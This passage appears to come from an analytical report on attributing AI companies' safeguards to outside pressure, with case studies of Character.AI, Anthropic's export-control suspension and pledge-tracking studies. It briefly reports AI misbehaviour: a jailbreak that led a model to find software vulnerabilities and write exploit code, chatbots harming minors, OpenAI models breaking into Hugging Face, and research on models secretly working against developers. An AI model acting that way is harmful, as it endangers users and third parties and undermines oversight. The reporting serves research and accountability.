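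In its final record of the programme, EPA (1999) reported that industry reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. By 1995 releases had fallen 55% from their 1988 level, or 47% from their 1990 level. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review by auditors who work for the US Congress, had already questioned who deserved the credit. About 40% of the cuts reported for 1988 to 1992 came before the programme began, and about 26% came from companies that never joined. (Some cuts may fall into both groups, so the two shares cannot simply be added.)

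The EPA's totals for participating and nonparticipating companies show why the starting date matters. The annual rates here are calculated from those totals.

| | Cut before the programme, 1988–1990 | Cut during the programme, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 20.5% (10.8% a year) | 54.6% (14.6% a year) |
| **Non-participants** | 7.1% (3.6% a year) | 35.8% (8.5% a year) |

Participants were already cutting faster than non-participants by about 7 percentage points a year before anyone could join, and the gap during the programme was about 6 points. Both groups sped up after 1990, and the non-participants sped up slightly more, so this simple comparison gives no sign that participation helped, although the right-hand column alone would suggest that it made a large difference. The comparison does not prove that the programme failed, because two years is a short baseline and the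 programme may also have influenced companies that never signed up. The EPA had invited thousands of them and made its technical advice available to all.

Other pressures were acting on the same chemicals. Two of them damage the ozone layer, and the United States was phasing them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Releases of those two fell by 86% between 1990 and 1995, compared with 40% for the other fifteen. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, note that amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 classified the programme's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and that companies expected strict technology standards to follow about ten years later. Some may have cut early for that reason. Others may have started after 1989, when the government first published each plant's releases and the largest polluters got bad press.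 Because the programme measured cuts from a 1988 baseline, all of these companies could join and get credit for cuts they had already made.

Researchers have disagreed about what remains once they allow for all this. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. They corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and for other differences between firms, and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied firms in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. (Madhu Khanna wrote the first paper and Neha Khanna the second.)

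The two papers cover different industries and years, and an effect in the chemical industry could disappear in an average across 19 industries. But the treatment of earlier cuts seems to matter most. Bi and Madhu Khanna report that the effect in the 2007 study vanishes after allowing for cuts that firms had made before the programme and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Griffiths and colleagues say that Vidovic and Khanna traced their result mainly to participants' ability to count earlier reductions. If a company was already cutting by 10% a year and continued at that rate after joining, researchers who ignore its earlier cuts may credit the programme with reductions that would have happened anyway.

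Later work studied individual plants rather than companies. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants had joined, and in Bi and Khanna's data only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by participating companies had joined. Treating all 5,832 as participants includes plants that made no commitment, which tends to hide any effect. Bi and Khanna found that the annual rate of reduction was 35% higher at participating plants, with the effect concentrated among those that joined in the first year. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also reports a significantly faster reduction at participating plants, and a weaker effect when the analysis uses company-level participation.

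Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used plant-level data too and found no effect. Their sample was 2,034 plants whose companies had all joined the programme, and they compared the plants that had made their own commitment with those that had not. Bi and Khanna had also included plants whose companies never joined. The narrower comparison removes many differences between companies, but it would miss the effect if joining led a company to cut pollution at all of its plants, because the committed plants would then look no better than the others.

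Both teams could at least measure what happened before 1991. US law required plants above a certain size to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they joined the programme, so figures for 1988 to 1990 already existed when it began. AI companies had no comparable duty to report their safeguards in July 2023, so a researcher who wants a baseline for the White House pledge has to assemble one from system cards, product announcements and conference speeches.

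## Claims by companies and governments that outsiders cannot check

The records that would show what a company would have done without a regulation, pledge or scandal, such as product plans and meeting minutes, are usually inside the company. Outsiders have to rely on what the company, or a government that dealt with it, chooses to tell them. Either may make claims about whether an internal measure exists, why the company adopted it, or what the company would have done otherwise.

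Claims that a measure exists are the easiest for someone with inside access to check. Developers disclose little about how they secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a company announces that it has tightened this security, an inspector could read the access logs and try to get past the controls without knowing anything about the company's history.

To check a claim about motive, an investigator needs records from the time of the decision, such as emails, budget requests and proposals that managers rejected. Even a full set may leave doubt, because executives can approve the same age check for different reasons, and the minutes may include only the reason that looks best to outsiders.

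A claim about what a company would have done without outside pressure should be supported by plans that predate that pressure. A roadmap with a launch date, a budget and named engineers is good evidence, but companies often postpone or cancel projects, as OpenAI apparently did with Media Manager. Even an honest executive can be wrong about what the company would have done.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

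On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its chatbot characters by 25 November. Until then, they would have a daily chat limit that started at two hours and fell over the following weeks. The company said it would also introduce a new system for checking ages, and that teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in effect from 25 November. Anyone can check the basic restriction by opening an account with a teenager's date of birth, but it is much harder to find out how many teenagers pass as adults.

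Character.AI had been under pressure for a year. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) describes several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and another by two Texas families, who alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to harm himself and attack his parents. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to Character.AI and other companies about companion chatbots. In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had kept flirting with a reporter who told it she was a child. California enacted SB 243 on 13 October, and two US senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors on 28 October.

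The timing weakens the case that the Senate bill caused the ban. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, discussed the ban with Rachel Metz of Bloomberg on the day the senators announced their proposal, so the company had already made its decision, though it could have known that the bill was coming. SB 243 was already law, but its break reminders and disclosure rules are much weaker than a ban on open-ended chat.

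According to SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025), the company said in a press release that it had decided on the change after considering "recent news reports raising questions", questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. The quoted passage does not mention the lawsuits. Anand told Metz that the company saw the future of AI entertainment as much more than chat, and that it would eventually have stopped minors from using these features anyway.

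These two statements can both be true. The press release is about what led to the decision in October 2025, while Anand was talking about whether the ban would ever have come. If the company had intended to end teenage chat in 2027 and questions from the FTC persuaded it to act in 2025, the pressure brought the ban forward by about two years.

Neither statement establishes the cause, though. "Eventually" has no date, so the pressure could have brought the safeguard forward by a week or by a decade, and no later event could prove Anand wrong. The press release lists what the company considered, but not what changed its mind. The company might have made the same decision after hearing only from parents.

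Anand gave a third account in an interview with TIME the following month. He said the timing had nothing to do with the legal cases, and that one factor was new research suggesting that long-term chatbot use could be unhealthy or was not fully understood. He stressed that the suit by Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, dated from before he became chief executive. But the suit was still pending when he made the decision, so its earlier date does not rule it out as a cause. The lawsuits could also have contributed indirectly, by prompting the news reports and regulators' questions that the company did acknowledge.

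Some earlier evidence supports Anand's account of the company's direction. In July 2025, two months before the FTC wrote to the company, he told CNN (2025) that he saw a bright future in interactive AI entertainment, but at that point he wanted people to create conversations as well as stories. The interview is evidence that the company planned to add new formats, but not that it planned to take chat away from teenagers.

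Anand also told TIME that he was "pretty sure" the company would bring typed chat back for minors once the technology was good enough. This makes it harder to interpret his claim that the company would eventually have introduced the ban anyway. If the technology had improved first, the company might never have introduced one.

The expected loss of users does not show why the company imposed the ban either. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expected to lose about 10% of its 20 million users. It presumably had a strong reason to accept that loss, but fear of large damages and a new business strategy could both be strong enough. Anand welcomed the Senate bill partly because teenagers might otherwise move to competitors without such a ban, so a company that expected a law for the whole industry would also have expected to lose less by moving first.

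Character.AI's earlier safeguards show that a release date is weak evidence of why a company acted. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that in October 2024 the company introduced changes to stop minors having sexual conversations with chatbots on the same day that Setzer's family sued. The company probably did not build them in a day, so either it was already working on them, or it knew that a lawsuit was likely and had them ready.

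The company's product roadmap from August 2025 would be more informative than any of these interviews. If it scheduled the end of teenage chat for early 2026, the FTC and the October news reports probably affected only the date. If no document mentioned the idea until after the FTC's letter, it would be much more likely that the pressure caused the ban itself. Drafts that described the lawsuits as the main risk would contradict what Anand told TIME.

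### Who gains from the explanation

Companies can benefit from either crediting outside pressure or denying it, so outsiders should not assume that they always play it down. A company that credits a regulator looks responsive and can blame the regulator for an unpopular restriction. Denying pressure lets a company keep its reputation for acting on principle and gives campaigners less reason to try again.

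Under Rule 407 of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person cannot use a later measure that would have made the injury less likely to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly so that defendants are not afraid to make their products safer. It gave Character.AI some assurance that plaintiffs in federal court could not present the ban to a jury as an admission that the earlier product was defective.

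The protection has gaps. A court may admit the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that the precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule applies only to measures taken after the injury, so it would not exclude the October 2025 ban from a lawsuit over a teenager harmed that December. Many federal courts have also declined to apply it to a company's own investigation of what went wrong.

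Lawyers therefore have reason to worry more about how the company explains a safeguard than about the safeguard itself. If an executive says a death prompted the change, plaintiffs may argue that the company knew its product was to blame. If the executive says the company had planned the change for years, they will ask why it waited. Anand's explanation, that the business was moving beyond chat anyway, may well be true, but he had reason to give it either way because it largely avoids both problems.

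A company's claim that it planned a safeguard before a scandal should change an observer's mind only a little, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose the observer starts with even odds, and companies make this claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Hearing the claim raises the probability that it is true from 50% to only 60%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A dated engineering plan is much harder to produce if there was no such work. If one turns up in 60% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones, finding it raises the probability from 50% to about 97%.

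Regulators and campaigners also have interests. An official who can point to a changed product has an argument for a bigger budget or stronger powers, and a campaign group can show donors that its methods work. (Ofcom's statement about changes at X, covered in the Grok case, is an example of a regulator's account.) But these groups don't always want to make a safeguard sound important. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the company's ban a "good first step" but told Bloomberg Law that it did not change the incentives to design such products differently (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Someone who wants further legislation may take credit for a safeguard while arguing that it achieves little.

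### An order and a request in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

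This restriction is unusually easy to attribute. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company disagreed with it but was complying. Anthropic had released the models that week and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Without the order, Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed available that evening. The order's text covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to tell users apart, so the restriction affected other users too.

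Outsiders know less about the government's reasons than about the order itself. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The company believed the order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Outsiders have mainly Anthropic's account of that evidence, and the company had a strong interest in making the order look unnecessary.

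The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

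It is less certain that the order led to the classifier than that it led to the suspension. Anthropic already had a policy of finding and fixing jailbreaks, so it might have dealt with this one anyway. But it considered the technique minor, and without the order it would have had less reason to block it so quickly when doing so hindered ordinary programmers. The order therefore probably affected when the classifier was introduced and how strict it was. Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation are harder to attribute, because the company said they combined existing work with new proposals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, including work with the government on standards for future releases. The quoted part does not make clear whether the government demanded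 these promises in return for lifting the controls.

OpenAI also restricted its first release of GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but there was no public order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government about their participation. The administration was developing a voluntary framework for testing models before release, following an executive order of 2 June. OpenAI said it was still working with the administration on that framework and on a repeatable process for future releases.

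The parties described the arrangement differently. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the criteria for approving customers were unclear. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that, after further government testing, the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a general launch. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. The general launch took place on 9 July.

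The official had a reason to insist on this, because the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. Lutnick had been less careful a week earlier, when he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The situations differed, since Anthropic's models were under a formal order at the time. Still, Lutnick was claiming credit for approving a model, which the other official denied the government does at all.

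OpenAI also had mixed motives for its account. By mentioning the request, it told impatient customers that the delay was not its choice. It also complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them. That complaint makes its account of the request more believable, because it was not an obvious way to please the administration. But elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI linked the phased release to its uncertainty about what the model could do. A limited release was also not unusual, since Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with only selected partners in April.

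OpenAI might therefore have staged the release without being asked, perhaps with more partners or for a shorter time. The request probably affected who got access during those two weeks, and it is the most likely reason the government had a role in choosing customers. It is less clear whether the request caused the whole restriction, or how freely OpenAI agreed to it. The government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could have feared the same treatment even without a threat. To find out, an investigator would need the messages between OpenAI and the government, and OpenAI's release plan from before the request.

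### Routes to the private evidence

Outsiders have several ways to learn what a company keeps private. Most work better for finding out what the company is doing now than why it started doing it.

| Route | Current practice | Decision records and motives |
|---|---|---|
| Court discovery | Yes, where relevant to the case | Yes, apart from privileged legal advice |
| Regulators' information powers | Yes | Only if the regulator asks for them |
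| Whistleblowers | Yes, for what they saw | Sometimes, depending on their role and documents |
| Independent audits | Yes | Possible with governance records and interviews |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Yes | Possible through staff and internal tools, but not a stated aim |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Yes, within narrow limits | Very little so far |

In **court discovery**, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question witnesses under oath. This offers the best chance of learning about motives, because lawyers can compare what executives said in public with what they wrote at the time. Rule 407 limits what a jury may hear about a later safeguard, but does not by itself prevent plaintiffs from obtaining documents about it. Legal privilege is a bigger obstacle, because a company that adopts a safeguard in response to a lawsuit has probably involved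 its lawyers in the discussion, and much of what they wrote will be confidential.

Lawsuits also often end before the evidence becomes public. In *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Nolan (January 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. If the settlements hold, no trial in those cases will test Anand's explanation.

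Regulators can demand information without proving that anyone broke the law. In its inquiry into companion chatbots, the FTC asked companies how they evaluated safety, limited use by children and warned parents, according to Ortutay (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. The answers could show which safeguards existed in September 2025, giving the FTC a baseline that researchers lack. But a company can list all its safeguards without explaining why it adopted any of them. A regulator interested in attribution would also have to ask when the company made each decision and request the supporting documents. Much of what it received would be confidential, and the regulator would have its own interest in what the evidence showed.

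Whistleblowers can reveal discussions that no outsider knew to ask about. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, described seeing outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access, even though Altman had publicly promised them access like an employee's. Balesni asked colleagues why these conversations were happening, and nobody had a good answer. This is direct evidence of confusion inside the company, but not of what Altman or other executives intended. A dismissed employee may also have a grievance, so documents and independent witnesses matter. Nolan recalls that internal documents obtained by Reuters in 2025 described what Meta allowed its chatbots to say to children. Leaked documents like these are good evidence of a policy, but they may not show who wanted it or why.

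**Independent audits** could verify more than most do today. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

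Such an audit checks whether a company's systems and practices are safe and match its claims. An auditor may need to know how managers decide to release a model, and in doing so could learn why the company adopted a safeguard. But the auditor can complete the audit without asking whether the company would have adopted the safeguard anyway. Someone would have to add that question, preferably before the company knew which answer would benefit it.

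Companies can also influence what auditors publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that OpenAI changed any findings, but readers could not tell whether the review had removed anything.

**METR's staff inside Anthropic** have better terms. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

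This access could uncover motives, because people who work in the same office hear how decisions are made. But the arrangement covers risks, incidents and the company's practices, and METR has no particular duty to investigate why Anthropic adopted each safeguard. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information are off limits. The last exclusion matters most for attribution. If Anthropic's lawyers advised it to add a safeguard because of a new law, METR might see the safeguard but not the advice.

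**OpenAI's embedded assessors** have narrower terms. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

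The rules on talking to staff make motives especially hard to study. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss a decision as they make it. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo may publish a finding based on employees' remarks only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

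More access would not solve everything, because outsiders may receive more material than they can analyse themselves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at the company investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) An investigator searching years of messages for the origin of one safeguard could have the same problem.

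The assessments are also safeguards whose origin is disputed. OpenAI wrote that they "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI's sentence fits both readings. Altman had also promised embedded evaluators in September, after the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge by Anthropic. The four assessors are unlikely to establish why OpenAI agreed to the assessments, since their agreements concern its models and tests. Transluce may at least learn more about how the company makes decisions, because it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on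 how test results affect model releases.

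## Studies that score companies against their pledges

Outsiders who cannot see a company's internal records can still compare what it publishes with what it promised. In a commitment-tracking study, researchers turn a pledge into a list of items, check each company's conduct against every item and add up the results. The totals measure compliance rather than what the pledge achieved, because a company can comply with a promise by continuing to do what it already did.

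### From eight promises to 480 scores

The most detailed study of this kind is by Wang and colleagues, who scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The three-page pledge has no criteria for judging whether a company has kept any of its eight promises. Wang and colleagues therefore split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each tied to a passage of the text, and wrote criteria for passing each one. The promise to protect model weights became three items: secure storage, a programme for detecting threats from insiders, and access limited to staff who need it. General cloud security did not pass the storage item, because the controls had to protect the weights specifically.

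They then collected what the companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, system cards, policies and research papers. They searched by hand and with a language model, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an item concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

Two members of the team independently scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The team blames many of the disagreements on the pledge's vague wording and on differences in how companies document their work.

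How researchers divide a promise into scored items can also change the result. Companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in a bug bounty they already run. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate items, so a company that does only one gets 50%, although it has arguably kept the promise. The average for this promise is 34.4%, but it would be 50% if either item earned full marks, because eight of the 16 companies passed at least one.

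### The results

On average, companies passed 53.3% of the items. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). (Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives the average as 52%.) Public reporting accounts for seven items and bounties for two, so reporting affects the total much more. Giving every promise equal weight lowers the average to 49%.

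| Promise | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance records | 4 | 92.2% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Internal and external testing | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34.4% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 22.9% |

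The highest average is inflated by eight companies that passed all four provenance items because their flagship models do not generate audio or images. The eight companies whose models do generate them average 83.9%, according to Wang and colleagues, or 84.4% if recalculated from their item scores. Six of these eight passed every item, Stability AI missed one, and Apple failed all four.

Wang and colleagues report the lowest average, for weight security, as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results section. They scored 16 companies on three items, so the two figures correspond to eight and eleven passes out of 48. The three extra passes appear to come from Palantir, which received all three points by default because, as far as the team knew, it does not develop frontier models. The paper's introduction still lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero.

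Of the 256 passes in the published justifications, 36 were given by default because the promise did not apply to the company. Half of Palantir's 14 points are of this kind. This is a defensible way to score compliance, since a company with no image model cannot break a promise about images, but none of the 36 is evidence that a company did anything.

### Why the scores do not measure the pledge's effect

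The scores estimate what companies did under the White House commitments (Y₁), but not what they would have done without them (Y₀). The scores could therefore be the same even if the commitments had changed nothing.

Wang and colleagues did not give the companies a separate score for their conduct before signing, so there is no baseline. They used a search tool to look for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence they accepted is older. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through a task force that dates from 2019. Two of Meta's points, for work on climate change and for AI education, are based on documents from 2022. These measures may well satisfy the pledge, but the companies cannot have introduced them because of it.

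Wang and colleagues also scored no company outside the pledge, such as Mistral or xAI, so their study doesn't show how developers behaved without signing. For example, every signatory passed the item on reporting what its models can do. They point out that market forces clearly encourage such reporting, and a company that never signed would also want customers to know what its model can do.

Companies chose whether to sign, and those that signed early may already have been behaving differently. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. The extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups signed more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was a better fit for the July group's existing business practices.

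Inflection's score gives this suspicion some support. The company signed in July but scored 36.7%, below the September average, while the other six July signatories averaged 74.4%. Those six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the kind of company seems to matter more than when it signed. However, one company is weak evidence, and Inflection's low score may partly reflect the loss of most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

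Companies also failed any applicable item for which there was no public evidence, even though the pledge required them to publish information only under its promise on public reporting. Salesforce disclosed 19 internal exercises in which staff tried to make its systems misbehave, but it failed the item on internal testing because it had not shown that the exercises covered the risk areas named in the pledge. Some companies may therefore deserve higher scores than they got.

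The rule about silence can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a company has restricted access to its model weights since 2021 but first mentions this in a blog post in 2024. A researcher who scored the company before and after the pledge would record a new safeguard, although only the blog post was new. The pledge might deserve credit for the disclosure, which has some value, but not for the restriction.

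Even a measure that clearly came after the pledge may have another cause. All 16 companies passed the item on joining a forum for shared safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The institute did not exist in July 2023, when the first companies signed the pledge, so none of them could have joined before then. But the consortium began with more than 200 members, most of which had never signed the pledge, so many of the signatories would probably have joined without it.

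### Subtracting the baseline

A hypothetical company passes 25 of the 30 items (83%), the same total as OpenAI. A researcher searches archived documents from before the company signed the pledge and finds that it already passed 15 of those 25. The pledge could therefore be the reason for the company's measures on at most ten of the 30 items (33%).

The researcher then finds that three of the ten measures are old practices the company had never mentioned in public, and that one appears in a product plan from the previous year. A new state law required two of the remaining six, so the pledge may explain them only in part or not at all. The last four have no obvious explanation besides the pledge, although competitors that never signed it might have adopted the same measures in the same year.

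Researchers have to do the subtraction item by item. Suppose the company passed 18 items before signing and 25 afterward, but dropped three of the original 18 along the way. Subtracting the totals would give seven new items, when the true number is ten.

The upper limit on the number of measures attributable to the pledge also depends on the baseline date. If the company introduced four of its 15 earlier measures while negotiating the pledge, it may have done so in anticipation. Moving the baseline to before the talks raises the limit from ten to 14.

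The limit applies only to whether a measure exists. The pledge could also have led the company to extend one of its older safeguards to more products, or kept it from dropping one. A yes-or-no item on whether a safeguard exists would miss both effects, because the company would pass both before and after the pledge.

### Scoring what companies report

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, assessed all 27 signatories against the accord's eight commitments in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It relied on what companies reported when given three opportunities to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and its own request in December.

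About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half provided a website update or answered the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. That figure measures only whether a company said anything on a subject, and the Brennan Center accepted the companies' statements without checking them.

The ratings therefore depend heavily on how well a company writes its report. Google said in its website update that it supported media literacy efforts, and was rated "partly met" on educating the public. In its reply to Warner, it described election information panels and a €25 million investment, and was rated "fully met" on the same commitment. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which sets out the method, attributes 65.5% of the "not met"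 ratings to companies that filed no report. Some of those companies may still have done a lot of work.

The Brennan Center handled irrelevant commitments better than Wang and colleagues did. It marked the commitments on content policies as not applicable to ARM, which designs processors and runs no social network, instead of giving the company credit for them.

The study has no baseline either, although one would have been especially useful here. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* describes the accord as building on companies' "ongoing work". According to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated content. The Brennan Center could have asked companies what they had changed because of the accord, but in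 its email to Amazon, which it later released (Brennan Center, 2025), it asked only for a statement on "progress toward meeting" the commitments.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review took a similar approach to the White House pledge. For its first anniversary, she contacted the seven original signatories, all of which replied except Inflection, and asked outside researchers to comment. She found more testing and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on sharing information and on reporting of flaws by outsiders. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it was unclear what the pledge had changed and whether companies would have taken these steps anyway. Researchers could survey companies about whether they would have, but the answers would need the same checks as any other claim about motive.

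Assessors can also reach opposite conclusions about the same measure. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding reports of flaws and cited the bug bounty it announced in April 2023. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, faulted the same programme for excluding problems with OpenAI's models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, thought the promise was so vague that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably met it.

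### Scoring safety frameworks

The Seoul pledge is easier to check, because companies promised to publish a specific document by a specific date. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

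A high grade is not evidence that the pledge had a large effect. Anthropic had a framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot be the reason it has one, though it may have influenced later versions. The pledge is more likely to have affected a company with a lower grade that had no framework before the summit. Meta, for example, published its framework one week before the deadline, which suggests that the pledge at least affected the date.

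Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the documents in far more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and deducted marks for phrases such as "we may consider" where a firm commitment was possible.

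Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding benchmark to identify gaps. The Seoul pledge never required companies to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, so the median does not mean that the typical company broke 82% of its pledge.

The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on every criterion. This is useful evidence of what companies could realistically promise. But it combines the best parts of twelve documents, so it doesn't estimate what any one company would have written with or without the pledge.

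Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks say. A company with careful procedures and a short document does badly, and a company that makes detailed promises and ignores them does well. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. (SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

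Stelling and colleagues kept their criteria fixed so that later scores would be comparable. The same criteria could still help with attribution if researchers applied them to the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, to see which commitments appeared only after it. That would establish a baseline for the companies' written commitments, but not for what they did.

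### A tracker built for attribution

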